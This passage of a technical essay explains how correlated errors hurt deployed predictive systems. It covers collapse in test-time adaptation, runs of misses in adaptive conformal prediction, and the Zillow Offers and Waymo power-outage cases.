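For a stream of 10,000 updates with nine shifts, a recovery time of 50 and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.05 + 500/10,000, or 10 percent. If correlation makes $C=5$, so that recovery takes five times as long, the limit rises to 30 percent. With a recovery time of 50 but 99 shifts, it is 55 percent.

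These limits cover the total time above the target, and the theory also indicates when that time occurs. In the correlated example, up to 25 percent of the stream can be above the target, in ten stretches of 250 consecutive updates, each at the start of the stream or just after a shift.

The target error must also be large enough to cover the difference between the staircase and the real stream. The upper limit on recovery time relies on the assumption that every update is correct on average and that correlation only makes it noisier. Batches dominated by one class can violate this assumption.

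### When the update works against the task

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement directly on ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to pictures from a thousand classes. They used the true labels to calculate how much the update that reduces entropy also reduces the real loss. A negative value means the model becomes more confident but less accurate. The results are for TENT, averaged over 15 corruptions.

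| Concentration parameter | Agreement | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions on which accuracy improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | +0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
| 0.1 | +0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
| 0.01 | +0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
| 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

Under the strongest correlation, the updates worked against the task. A longer stream of the same kind would not fix this, because the problem is the updates' direction, not their noise. Developers also can't monitor agreement in ordinary use, because calculating it requires labels, which test-time adaptation is meant to do without.

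A concentration of 0.1 had little effect here but was disastrous on CIFAR10-C, which has only ten classes, so the parameter can't be used to compare correlation across datasets. According to *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026), the UniTTA benchmark instead generates 36 kinds of artificial stream from a Markov transition matrix, a larger version of the retailer's Markov chain.

### Collapse on long streams

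Small errors can build up even if the classes are well mixed, because the model trains on its own predictions, including the wrong ones. Eventually it may assign almost every picture to a few classes, which researchers call collapse. The retailer's bad spells end when outside conditions improve, but a collapsed model may never recover unless something resets it, because it keeps training on its own errors.

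*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares ways of resetting models on long streams in which one corruption gradually replaces another. ETA refines TENT by learning only from pictures whose predictions are confident and differ from recent ones. The table gives accuracy on the hardest streams for ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, and for a vision transformer without it.

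| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.3% | 14.8% |
| ETA without resets | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| ETA with resets at fixed intervals | 9.8% | 23.3% |
| ETA with adaptive resets | 17.1% | 24.5% |

A reset restores the model's original parameters, unlike a lender's scheduled retraining, which learns from new labels. The adaptive method resets the model when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they have been on average recently. It starts with the layers nearest the output and also pulls important parameters back towards values from earlier in the stream. The adaptive timing accounts for part of the gain. In a test on another method, ROID, resetting at a fixed interval instead lowered accuracy from 21.4 to 17.2 percent.

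Resetting at fixed intervals works less well when the data changes at irregular times. On one set of hard streams, fixed-interval resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6 to 14.0 percent when every corruption lasted the same length of time, but lowered it from 16.5 to 16.0 percent when the durations varied at random. Adaptive resets gave about 21 percent in both cases.

The trigger responds the same way to a collapsing model and to a stream that really contains a run of one class. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset is useful either way, because both lead to biased updates. They report that their method lost only 0.4 points of accuracy on a correlated version of ImageNet-C. But this was a mild test, because the concentration was 0.1 and ETA without resets lost nothing on the same stream.

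In another common safeguard, a "student" model learns from the predictions of a more stable "teacher". The teacher's parameters are usually a moving average of the student's, in which each update keeps 99.9 percent of the old value and takes the rest from the student. The weight of the original parameters falls to 37 percent after 1,000 updates and below 1 percent after 5,000, by which point the student's accumulated errors have passed into the teacher.

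*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) repeated standard test streams 20 times to compare teachers that change during adaptation ("moving" teachers) with fixed ones. On ImageNet-C, with a simple training objective, average accuracy with a moving teacher was 27.3 percent over one pass but 7.9 percent over 20, well below the frozen model's 18.0 percent. With a fixed teacher, it was 28.8 percent over one pass and 31.3 percent over 20. Across four established methods, five benchmarks and two batch sizes, moving teachers left the model at least one point worse than no adaptation in 21 of 40 cases, compared with three for fixed teachers.

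Fixed teachers also limit how much a model can learn. CoTTA's accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C stream was 52.8 percent with its usual teacher and 35.4 percent with a fixed one. A teacher that updated even more slowly than the usual one also beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes, but fell well below it over 100. A developer who runs only a short test could therefore choose a method that fails in longer use. When Sójka and colleagues tested streams with temporally correlated classes, fixed teachers did better than moving ones but still lost accuracy.

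### Models without batch normalisation

Group normalisation and layer normalisation calculate means and standard deviations within each image, so the rest of the batch can't distort them. This removes one cause of failure, but a model can still learn from its own errors.

Döbler, Marencke and colleagues tested a vision transformer on shuffled pictures and on the same pictures sorted by class (*Diversity-Aware Buffer for Coping with Temporally Correlated Data Streams*, 2024). With TENT, sorting barely changed the error on artistic renditions of objects, from 53.3 to 53.4 percent, and lowered the error on sketches from 70.5 to 66.7 percent. With EATA, which is ETA with a safeguard against forgetting, sorting raised the error on both renditions and sketches by about four percentage points. On ImageNet-C, TENT's error was much higher on the sorted stream, but that stream was also ten times as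 long, so the cause is unclear.

The order of the data can matter far more when a model updates after every image. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran a vision transformer through 15 corruptions in sequence without resetting it. With the update method EATA, accuracy was 59.9 percent when the classes were shuffled and 9.1 percent when each class arrived as a block. With SAR, it fell from 59.2 to 50.4 percent, and with DeYO it stayed at about 61 percent in both orders. The effect of correlation therefore depends heavily on which predictions a method learns from.

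Shuffling the data doesn't make these methods safe either. Hwang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with group normalisation 100 times on foggy pictures, using a different random order each time. They counted a run as collapsed if accuracy fell below 5 percent. TENT collapsed in every run, DeYO in 66 and ReCAP in 33. ReCAP's average accuracy of 39 percent is not typical of its runs, because most must have reached nearly 60 percent while a third fell close to zero. Hwang and colleagues' own method never collapsed, though 100 runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to about 3 percent.

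Long-lasting class imbalance is also dangerous, at least for a model that learns quickly. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) showed a vision transformer more than 400,000 pictures in five passes, with the same 50 of 1,000 classes making up about 84 percent of the stream. When the model updated itself with EATA, its average error rose from 58.1 percent in the first pass to 78.6 percent in the fifth, and one of three runs collapsed. When they adjusted recent predictions to give every class a roughly equal share before the model learned from them, the error in the fifth pass was 48.7 percent and no run collapsed.

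The experiment used a learning rate 30 times the one at which EATA had been stable on another skewed stream, and it left out EATA's safeguard against forgetting. Equal shares of predictions across classes can also be the wrong target. When only 50 classes appeared and the model learned slowly, EATA reduced its error to 44.2 percent by the fifth pass, compared with 48.7 percent when Amar and Lindenbaum balanced the predictions. Specialising in the classes that keep appearing is useful if they are the only ones, but there is no way to be sure of that without labels.

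Language models generally use layer normalisation or a similar method, so a run of similar requests would not distort their normalisation as it does in batch-normalised classifiers. A language model that learned from its own outputs could still reinforce its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues cite several methods for adapting language models during use, but they tested only a simulated problem and image classifiers, so they don't estimate how large this effect would be in language models. A frozen language model avoids this particular failure because one user's requests can't change how it answers the next user.

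## Prediction intervals that keep their average but miss in runs

A forecasting system can leave its model unchanged and update only the margin of error around each forecast. Unlike test-time adaptation, this uses the true outcomes as they arrive. One popular method keeps the long-run miss rate on target for any sequence of data, but many misses can still occur in a row.

### From past errors to an interval

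Suppose the retailer forecasts how many messages it will receive each day and wants a range that contains the true number 90 percent of the time. Conformal prediction builds this range from past errors. In the common "split" version, the retailer fits its model on some days, sets aside $n$ others, and records the size of the model's error on each day it set aside. For a target miss rate $\alpha$, the margin on either side of the forecast is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these errors. With 99 days set aside and $\alpha=0.1$, it is the 90th smallest. If that error is 120 messages and tomorrow's forecast is 1,000, the interval runs from 880 to 1,120.

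This works for any model, however bad, if the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but drifting data are not. If a product launch makes demand more erratic, tomorrow's error is more likely to rank near the top, and the interval will miss more than 10 percent of the time.

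### How much coverage drift can cost

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, or the probability that one does. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit how much of it drift can remove. Let $Z$ be the sequence of past observations followed by the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new observation and the $i$-th past one swapped. $R(Z)$ and $R(Z^i)$ are the corresponding lists of errors. If the method gives past error $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, then

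$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The loss of coverage is therefore at most a weighted average of how much each swap changes the distribution of errors. If the data are exchangeable, no swap changes this distribution, so the loss is zero.

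The bound is smaller when recent errors get more weight. Suppose the observations are independent, their distribution changes by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and an error from $k$ steps ago has weight $\rho^k$. The coverage loss is then at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$, or two percentage points for $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\rho=0.99$. The bound can be much larger soon after an abrupt change. If conditions changed completely $k$ steps ago, it is about $\rho^k$, which for $\rho=0.99$ is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300.

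Barber and colleagues tested the weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, using a version of conformal prediction that refits the model at every step. The target coverage was 90 percent.

| Method | Coverage, original order | Average width | Coverage, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
| Recent errors count more | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
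| Recent data also count more in fitting the model | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

With equal weights, coverage averaged 85.2 percent, but it was lower for a long stretch in the middle of the record, when transfers were noisier, and then recovered. Weighting the errors alone made the intervals wider. Also weighting the data used to fit the model improved the forecasts, which made the intervals narrower than they were with equal weights.

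### Letting misses set the width

These weights have to be chosen in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead let each hit or miss adjust the next interval. Their method replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a level $\alpha_t$ that changes at every step. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if interval $t$ misses and 0 if it doesn't. The update is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

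where $\gamma$ is the step size. A lower level gives a wider interval. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss. If the level falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss.

These two extremes keep $\alpha_t$ between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates gives

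$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

and since the left side is bounded, the sum on the right must be too. Rearranging gives the guarantee:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The proof assumes nothing about the data, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses every outcome. But the method needs each outcome before it makes the next prediction, so a lender that learns of defaults years later could not use this version. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem.

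### Stock prices and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock volatility, measured as the square of the daily return. They refitted a standard volatility model to the previous 1,250 trading days at each step and set $\gamma$ to 0.005. They measured local coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value over 500 trading days, about two years. If misses were independent, this share would have a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points around 90 percent.

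The adaptive method's local coverage stayed within the range expected from independent misses, while the local coverage of fixed-level intervals strayed far from 90 percent. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed method failed during the 2008 financial crisis and the adaptive one did not. Gibbs and Candès chose four of 12 stocks for their main comparison because the fixed method clearly failed on those four, so the comparison doesn't show how often adaptation is needed. They report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

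The adaptive method's success also depended on dividing each error by the predicted volatility, which kept the distribution of the scaled errors fairly stable. With raw errors, the method's local coverage swung much more widely.

The second test predicted votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties in 2020. Gibbs and Candès ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, and at random within each zone, to imitate the order in which results arrive. Measured over stretches of 300 counties, the fixed method's coverage fell sharply when the time zone changed. The adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90 percent and varied about as much as it would if misses were independent.

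Good local coverage over 500 days can hide a shorter failure. If 23 intervals in a row miss and the other 477 miss at the usual 10 percent rate, local coverage is still about 86 percent, even though the intervals are useless for more than a month of trading.

### Nine hundred hits and a hundred misses

The adaptive method permits such a run. Starting from a level of 0.1 with $\gamma=0.005$, it can miss 23 times in a row before the level falls below 0 and the interval becomes infinite. If every finite interval still misses after that, the method settles into about nine infinite intervals for every miss, which returns the miss rate to 10 percent without producing any useful intervals.

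Calm periods make longer runs of misses possible. After 900 hits in a row, the level has risen from 0.1 to 0.55. A hundred misses in a row would then bring it back to 0.1 without producing an infinite interval. The miss rate over the 1,000 steps is exactly 10 percent, and the guarantee holds equally for this sequence and for one with a miss at every tenth step.

For these settings, the right side of the guarantee is $181/T$, so the miss rate can be off by 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps (about four years of trading days) and by about 2 points after 10,000. Most of this allowance is for too few misses. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) gives a separate limit for too many misses, which is only 2.1 points over the first 1,000 steps. But this limit depends on the level starting at 0.1. A later stretch of 1,000 steps may start at a much higher level,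 and Fang's limit there is 20 points, so up to 30 percent of the intervals could miss.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point out that a method can reach its long-run coverage target using only infinite and empty intervals. For a 10 percent miss rate, it could repeat a cycle of nine infinite intervals and one empty one, which requires no forecasting. The documentation of *conformalForecast* (2026), a forecasting package, also warns that long-run validity does not imply coverage in every local window.

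### Dependence without drift

Dependence between observations does little harm to average coverage by itself. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) shows that ordinary split conformal prediction remains approximately valid if the series is stationary (its distribution does not change over time) and the dependence fades quickly as observations get further apart in time. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) cites an earlier result that the loss of coverage is of order $\sqrt{t_{\mathrm{mix}}/n}$, where $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is roughly how long the dependence takes to fade.

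Actual losses of coverage can be much smaller than the theoretical worst case. *Doubly Robust Adaptive Conformal Inference for Causal Effects Under Temporal Dependence* (2026) simulated 2,000 steps of an autoregressive process. The theoretical worst-case loss rose from 3.3 points at an autocorrelation of 0.90 to 23 points at 0.99, but measured coverage hardly changed.

These results concern average coverage and give little information about how misses are grouped. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) examines how dependence changes the spread of the coverage a user observes. It proves a central limit theorem for series with short memory, so their observed coverage is approximately normal over long test periods. With very long memory, this approximation can fail, which would make the usual normal error bars misleading.

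Gibbs and Candès identify two opposing effects on the adaptive method. Each miss widens the next interval, which makes another miss less likely. But if the data remain in an unusually variable state and the method hasn't fully adjusted, one miss tends to follow another. In their bound for data driven by a Markov chain, persistence multiplies the variance from this second effect by $(1+\eta)/(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ measures how slowly the chain's dependence on its past state fades. For the retailer's chain of good and bad weeks, $\eta$ is 0.79 and the factor is 8.5.

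### Guarantees for shorter stretches

Several newer methods aim for good coverage throughout, under different assumptions. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that revises past predictions as new data arrive, so that old errors better reflect current conditions. In simulations with a shift after 250 steps, its coverage over 250-step windows stayed close to 90 percent, while existing methods had difficulty maintaining that level. Yet the standard adaptive method's average coverage in the same simulations was 91 to 96 percent, above the target.

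Liang and colleagues' method, DriftOCP, recalibrates when it detects drift, which it does by checking whether the number of misses in any recent block is too far from its expected value. They assume observations are independent, with a distribution that either changes abruptly $N$ times or drifts smoothly. With abrupt changes, the average gap between actual and target coverage over $T$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt{(N+1)/T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method of this kind can do substantially better.

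That bound shrinks over time only if changes become rarer. The retailer's conditions switch about twice every 100 weeks, so $N$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound never approaches zero. The alarm threshold in the proof is also very high. In a round of predictions that starts at step 1,093 and lasts 2,187 steps, the alarm would go off only after nearly 6,000 consecutive misses, which is more than the round can contain. Stopping short runs would require a much lower threshold.

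Fang proves that, without assumptions about drift, no method can guarantee every finite interval, because some sudden change would make it miss almost certainly. He therefore controls the average of the true miss probabilities, either since the start or over a recent window. In 500 simulated runs with two shifts and a 5 percent target, his method kept the average since the start below 5 percent throughout every run. With the standard adaptive method, that average exceeded 5 percent at some point in almost every run.

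The drawback is a large number of infinite intervals. At 95 percent confidence, one version of Fang's method gives only infinite intervals for about the first 310 steps. Using a fixed recent window produces far more of them. A window of 500 steps allows 25 misses at a 5 percent target, but the method's safety margins alone add up to more than 26, so the guarantee can hold only if at most 25 of the 500 intervals are finite. Windows that lengthen as monitoring continues avoid this problem but take longer to reveal a new run of misses.

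*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies a limit that the total number of misses may never exceed. At a 10 percent target, the first nine prediction sets must include every possible answer, and the tenth is the first that may miss. Even when the data are independent and their distribution is known, the limit requires larger sets than ordinary conformal prediction. Liu notes that it still doesn't ensure coverage over recent windows. The sequence of 900 hits followed by 100 misses stays within the limit at every step.

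### Faster reaction, less steady intervals

A larger step size shortens the runs of misses that the adaptive method permits, but makes the intervals fluctuate more when the data distribution has not changed. The following table uses a target miss rate of 10 percent. Its last column assumes independent data and correctly estimated error quantiles, in which case the miss probability has a variance of about $\gamma\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$.

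| Step size | Longest run of misses from level 0.1 | From level 0.3 | Limit on excess misses in a later 1,000 steps | Standard deviation of miss probability in steady conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 112 | 334 | none | 0.7 points |
| 0.005 | 23 | 67 | 20 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.02 | 6 | 17 | 5 points | 3.0 points |
| 0.05 | 3 | 7 | 2 points | 4.7 points |

At a step size of 0.05, three misses in a row are enough to make the interval infinite. If misses are independent and occur at a 10 percent rate, this happens about once in 1,100 steps, so a user would sometimes get a useless interval just by chance. At a step size of 0.001, these false reactions are rare, but a real failure could last for months if forecasts are made daily.

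Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that some of this unsteadiness is unavoidable. Even with perfect intervals, the miss rate over $T$ predictions varies by chance, by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. A method that must keep the rate closer to its target than this has to offset the chance variation by deliberately making some intervals too wide and others too narrow. A looser limit can be enforced on independent data with little harm to the intervals. To do this, Gui and colleagues use ordinary conformal intervals and switch to an infinite or empty one only when the next outcome could break the limit.

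Their method is steadier than the adaptive one in calm conditions, but it can allow a longer run of misses. Suppose the number of misses may differ from its target by up to $0.5\sqrt T$, which is 50 at step 10,000. If the count is 50 below target after a calm period, a sudden change could cause more than 100 misses in a row before the method has to give an infinite interval.

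## Zillow's house buying and Waymo's power cut: one change that reached every case

Errors can come in runs over time, but one change can also cause many at once. This happened to Zillow, an American property website that bought houses to resell, over several months in 2021, and to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, within a few hours in December 2025. Both cases drew attention because they went wrong, so they show how this can happen but not how often it does.

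### How Zillow priced a house

Zillow Offers bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and sold them on the open market. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a Seattle federal court's order in a lawsuit by investors, summarises the investors' account of how Zillow set prices. Zillow started with the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a house's current value. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate, and computer models then predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. In February 2021 Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without the expert.

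On Zillow's earnings call that November, chief executive Rich Barton said the business had depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead (Zillow Group, 2021). It aimed for an average return per house within two percentage points of break-even.

Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing for 2021, gives the Zestimate a median error of 2.65 percent for houses on the market and 7.26 percent for other houses. Many such errors are specific to one house. An unrecorded leak may make one estimate too high, and a new kitchen may make another too low. Over thousands of houses, these errors largely cancel. An error in forecasting house price growth doesn't cancel, because it pushes every forecast in the same direction.

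### Averaging errors that share a cause

Suppose a company makes $n$ errors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $c$. The variance of their average combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)c\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left[c+\frac{1-c}{n}\right].$$

As $n$ grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero but $c$ remains. For 1,000 houses and $c=0.2$, the bracket is 0.2008, compared with 0.001 for independent errors. The standard deviation of the average is about 14 times as large, so spreading purchases over 1,000 houses gives no more protection than buying five houses with independent errors.

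The next table is hypothetical. It assumes 1,000 houses with normally distributed errors, a mean error of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percent, which is close to what a median error of 7.26 percent would imply.

| Correlation between houses | Standard deviation of the average error | Equivalent number of independent houses | Chance that the average misses a band of ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
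| 0 | 0.3% | 1,000 | almost zero |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 91 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 2.3% | 20 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 5 | 66% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice by comparing individual houses. But with that correlation, a miss that would otherwise practically never happen should be expected every few years, if each quarter is independent of the others.

### From a gain to a loss in two quarters

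In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow's average return was 576 basis points above break-even, far outside its target. Its chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said its forecasts had not kept up with the rapid rise in house prices in the first half of the year. Zillow decided to buy houses faster. Prices kept rising in the second half, but much more slowly, and Zillow found that it had agreed to pay more for houses than it could expect to recover.

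Zillow had also bought many houses in a short time. Michigan Public (2021) reports that it bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. The value of its housing inventory rose from $0.49 billion to $3.76 billion in nine months, according to Zillow Group's *Exhibit 99.2*, a supplement to its quarterly results. When Zillow decided to close the business, it held about 9,800 houses and had 8,200 more under contract, as RISMedia (2021) reports. These figures imply that at least two-thirds of the houses it held came from a single quarter's purchases, so most had been bought using forecasts from the same few months.

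On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It also announced a write-down of $304 million, about 7.5 percent of the value of the houses it held.

Independent errors would also have produced a write-down, so the write-down alone doesn't prove that the errors shared a cause. Zillow recorded it on houses that had cost more than they were now likely to bring in, and expected gains on other houses don't offset such losses. If the errors were independent, with the 10 percent standard deviation in the table, and the houses broke even on average, the write-down would be about 4 percent of the stock.

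The average return on completed sales is better evidence, because it includes gains as well as losses. In its letter to shareholders the following February, Zillow (2022) reported that the 8,353 houses it sold in the fourth quarter had lost an average of $24,738 each before interest, or 6.2 percent of revenue. If the errors were independent and centred on break-even, the average over that many houses would have a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points, and a loss of 6.2 percent would be essentially impossible. At $c=0.2$, a loss at least that large would occur in about one quarter in twelve. But these sales give only one draw of whatever they had in common, so they can't be used to estimate $c$.

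In November, Zillow expected to write down a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, but houses sold for more than it had predicted and the write-down was $93 million. The errors were again mostly in one direction, this time in Zillow's favour.

Write-downs for the whole year came to $408 million, less than half of the Homes segment's $881 million pre-tax loss. The rest included the costs of staff, selling, interest and closing the business.

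### Forecasts, overlays and delays

Barton blamed unpredictable house prices. This explanation fits the swing from a large gain to a large loss, but it is also the one that reflects best on management.

The investors blame management's pricing. They allege that Zillow fell behind its purchasing targets and responded with "Project Ketchup", which added "overlays" to the prices its algorithm and analysts had recommended. They say, citing former employees, that the overlays raised offers by an average of 400 to 800 basis points across all markets between about June and August 2021. Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026), a collection of rulings filed with its petition to the US Supreme Court, records Zillow's argument that it had not revealed the manual overlays until November 2021. That argument presupposes that overlays existed, but not that they were as large or as harmful as the investors claim.

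An overlay that adds the same percentage to every offer shifts the average error, and buying more houses doesn't average that shift out. The alleged additions of 4 to 8 percent are about the size of the fourth-quarter loss, so they could account for most of it. But the investors also allege that Zillow was underestimating price growth when it introduced the overlays. Part of the increase may therefore have corrected forecasts that were too low, and become an overpayment only when growth slowed. In that case the forecasts and the overlays together caused the loss, and the public documents don't show how much of it came from each.

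Renovation delays made matters worse. Zillow stopped signing new purchases in October 2021, citing a backlog of renovations and a shortage of workers and supplies. The investors allege that Zillow had caused much of the backlog by asking contractors to do more jobs for less money until some refused. At the third quarter's rate of sales, 9,800 houses would have taken almost ten months to sell, well beyond the three to six months Zillow was trying to forecast. At the fourth quarter's faster rate, they would have taken three and a half months.

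But delays can't explain the whole loss. Most of the further write-downs that Zillow expected in November were on houses it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. Renovations on these houses could not yet have run late, so the expected losses suggest that Zillow had agreed to pay too much.

The courts have not decided which account is right. The trial judge let most of the investors' claims go ahead in 2022 and allowed the investors to sue as a class in 2024. An appeals court upheld the class ruling in 2025. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

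### Why Zillow closed the business

Barton said Zillow could have solved its operational problems, and its forecasting problems in most markets. He closed the business because it needed to be much larger, by his account 10 or 20 times its size, to make a steady profit. When Zillow included the price swings of 2021 in its plans for a business that size, it found a high likelihood that the business would at some point endanger the whole company.

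The formula for correlated errors supports the same worry. Buying 20 times as many houses multiplies the spread of the total loss by about 4.5 (the square root of 20) if errors are independent, but by almost 20 if $c=0.2$. Buying more houses therefore provides little of the safety that an insurer gets from adding unrelated customers.

Zillow stopped buying houses partly because of the risk, but also because about 90 percent of the serious sellers who asked it for an offer didn't sell to it. Barton thought some of them left with a worse opinion of the brand.

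### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that the outage affected over 130,000 customers and that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area.

Waymo gave its account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it should cross. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

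At a later City Hall hearing, Waymo said that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for its entire fleet. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, fewer than one for every hundred dark signals crossed, although some stops may have gone unreported. The cars did well per crossing, but the stops did so much harm because they happened in one city within a few hours, when the roads were already jammed.

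Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reconstructs the evening from the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m. Waymo said it was still carrying passengers. At 5:46 the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 the chief executive wrote that all reported locations were clear. Service resumed the next day.

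According to Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to move one car before they could free the next. Remote help may work badly in this situation if it deals with each car separately.

Accounts differ on why the cars stopped. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo, while Waymo's account mentions only the surge in requests. The difference matters because extra staff can shorten a queue of requests, but a car with no connection needs a safe course of action that it can take alone. Neither account gives the number of stops due to each cause.

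### A hypothetical queue

Waymo hasn't published how many requests its staff received, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests a minute and receive 30 on average. If cars send requests independently, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{30}\approx 5.5$. Capacity is then almost 13 standard deviations above the average, and a manager might reasonably think the company has too many staff.

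Now suppose a shared disruption raises demand to 300 requests a minute. The backlog grows by 200 a minute, so after ten minutes 2,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 20 minutes for an answer. If demand then drops back to 30, staff reduce the backlog by 70 a minute and need another 29 minutes to clear it, which brings the total period of delays to almost 40 minutes. Average demand over the whole day is still only about 32 requests a minute, less than a third of capacity.

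A real backlog would grow more slowly as it got longer, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't usually send new requests. With 800 cars, the backlog could never reach 2,000 requests, but it would level off only once much of the fleet was standing still. Cars blocking one another would make it grow faster, since a blocked car may need help it wouldn't otherwise have requested.

In this example, the company could stop the backlog from growing by tripling its staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day, or by cutting the cars' requests to a third. Waymo chose to reduce requests. It updated the whole fleet to give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark traffic signals more decisively. The cars now depend less on the staff but more on this information, and an error in it could affect every car in the area at once.

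### What regulators did next

Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that California's two regulators of driverless taxis said they were looking into the incident, and that one was already drafting rules for remote drivers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted companies to prove that their cars could handle an earthquake, which could damage roads, power and mobile networks at once.

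Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor then asked the state for new standards covering both emergencies and major events. A holiday crowd can disrupt a whole fleet even when every traffic signal works, and information about power cuts would help little in that case.

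### How insurers model losses that arrive together

Insurers and banks have long had to estimate the chance that many losses will happen at once. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies their tools to work that combines AI with other processes. The method divides the work into stages, gives each stage a distribution of losses, specifies how the stages depend on one another, and then simulates the whole process many times. For Zillow, the stages could be forecasting, renovation and resale. A late renovation would then mean that the price forecast had to hold for longer.

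If a stage moves between a few states, such as working, partly failed and under repair, a Markov chain can describe it. For continuous quantities such as cost or delay, Perrier uses copulas. A copula $C$ is a function that joins the separate distributions $F_1,\ldots,F_n$ into one:

$$F(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=C\big(F_1(x_1),\ldots,F_n(x_n)\big).$$

This lets an analyst describe how each stage behaves alone and then decide separately how strongly the stages fail together.

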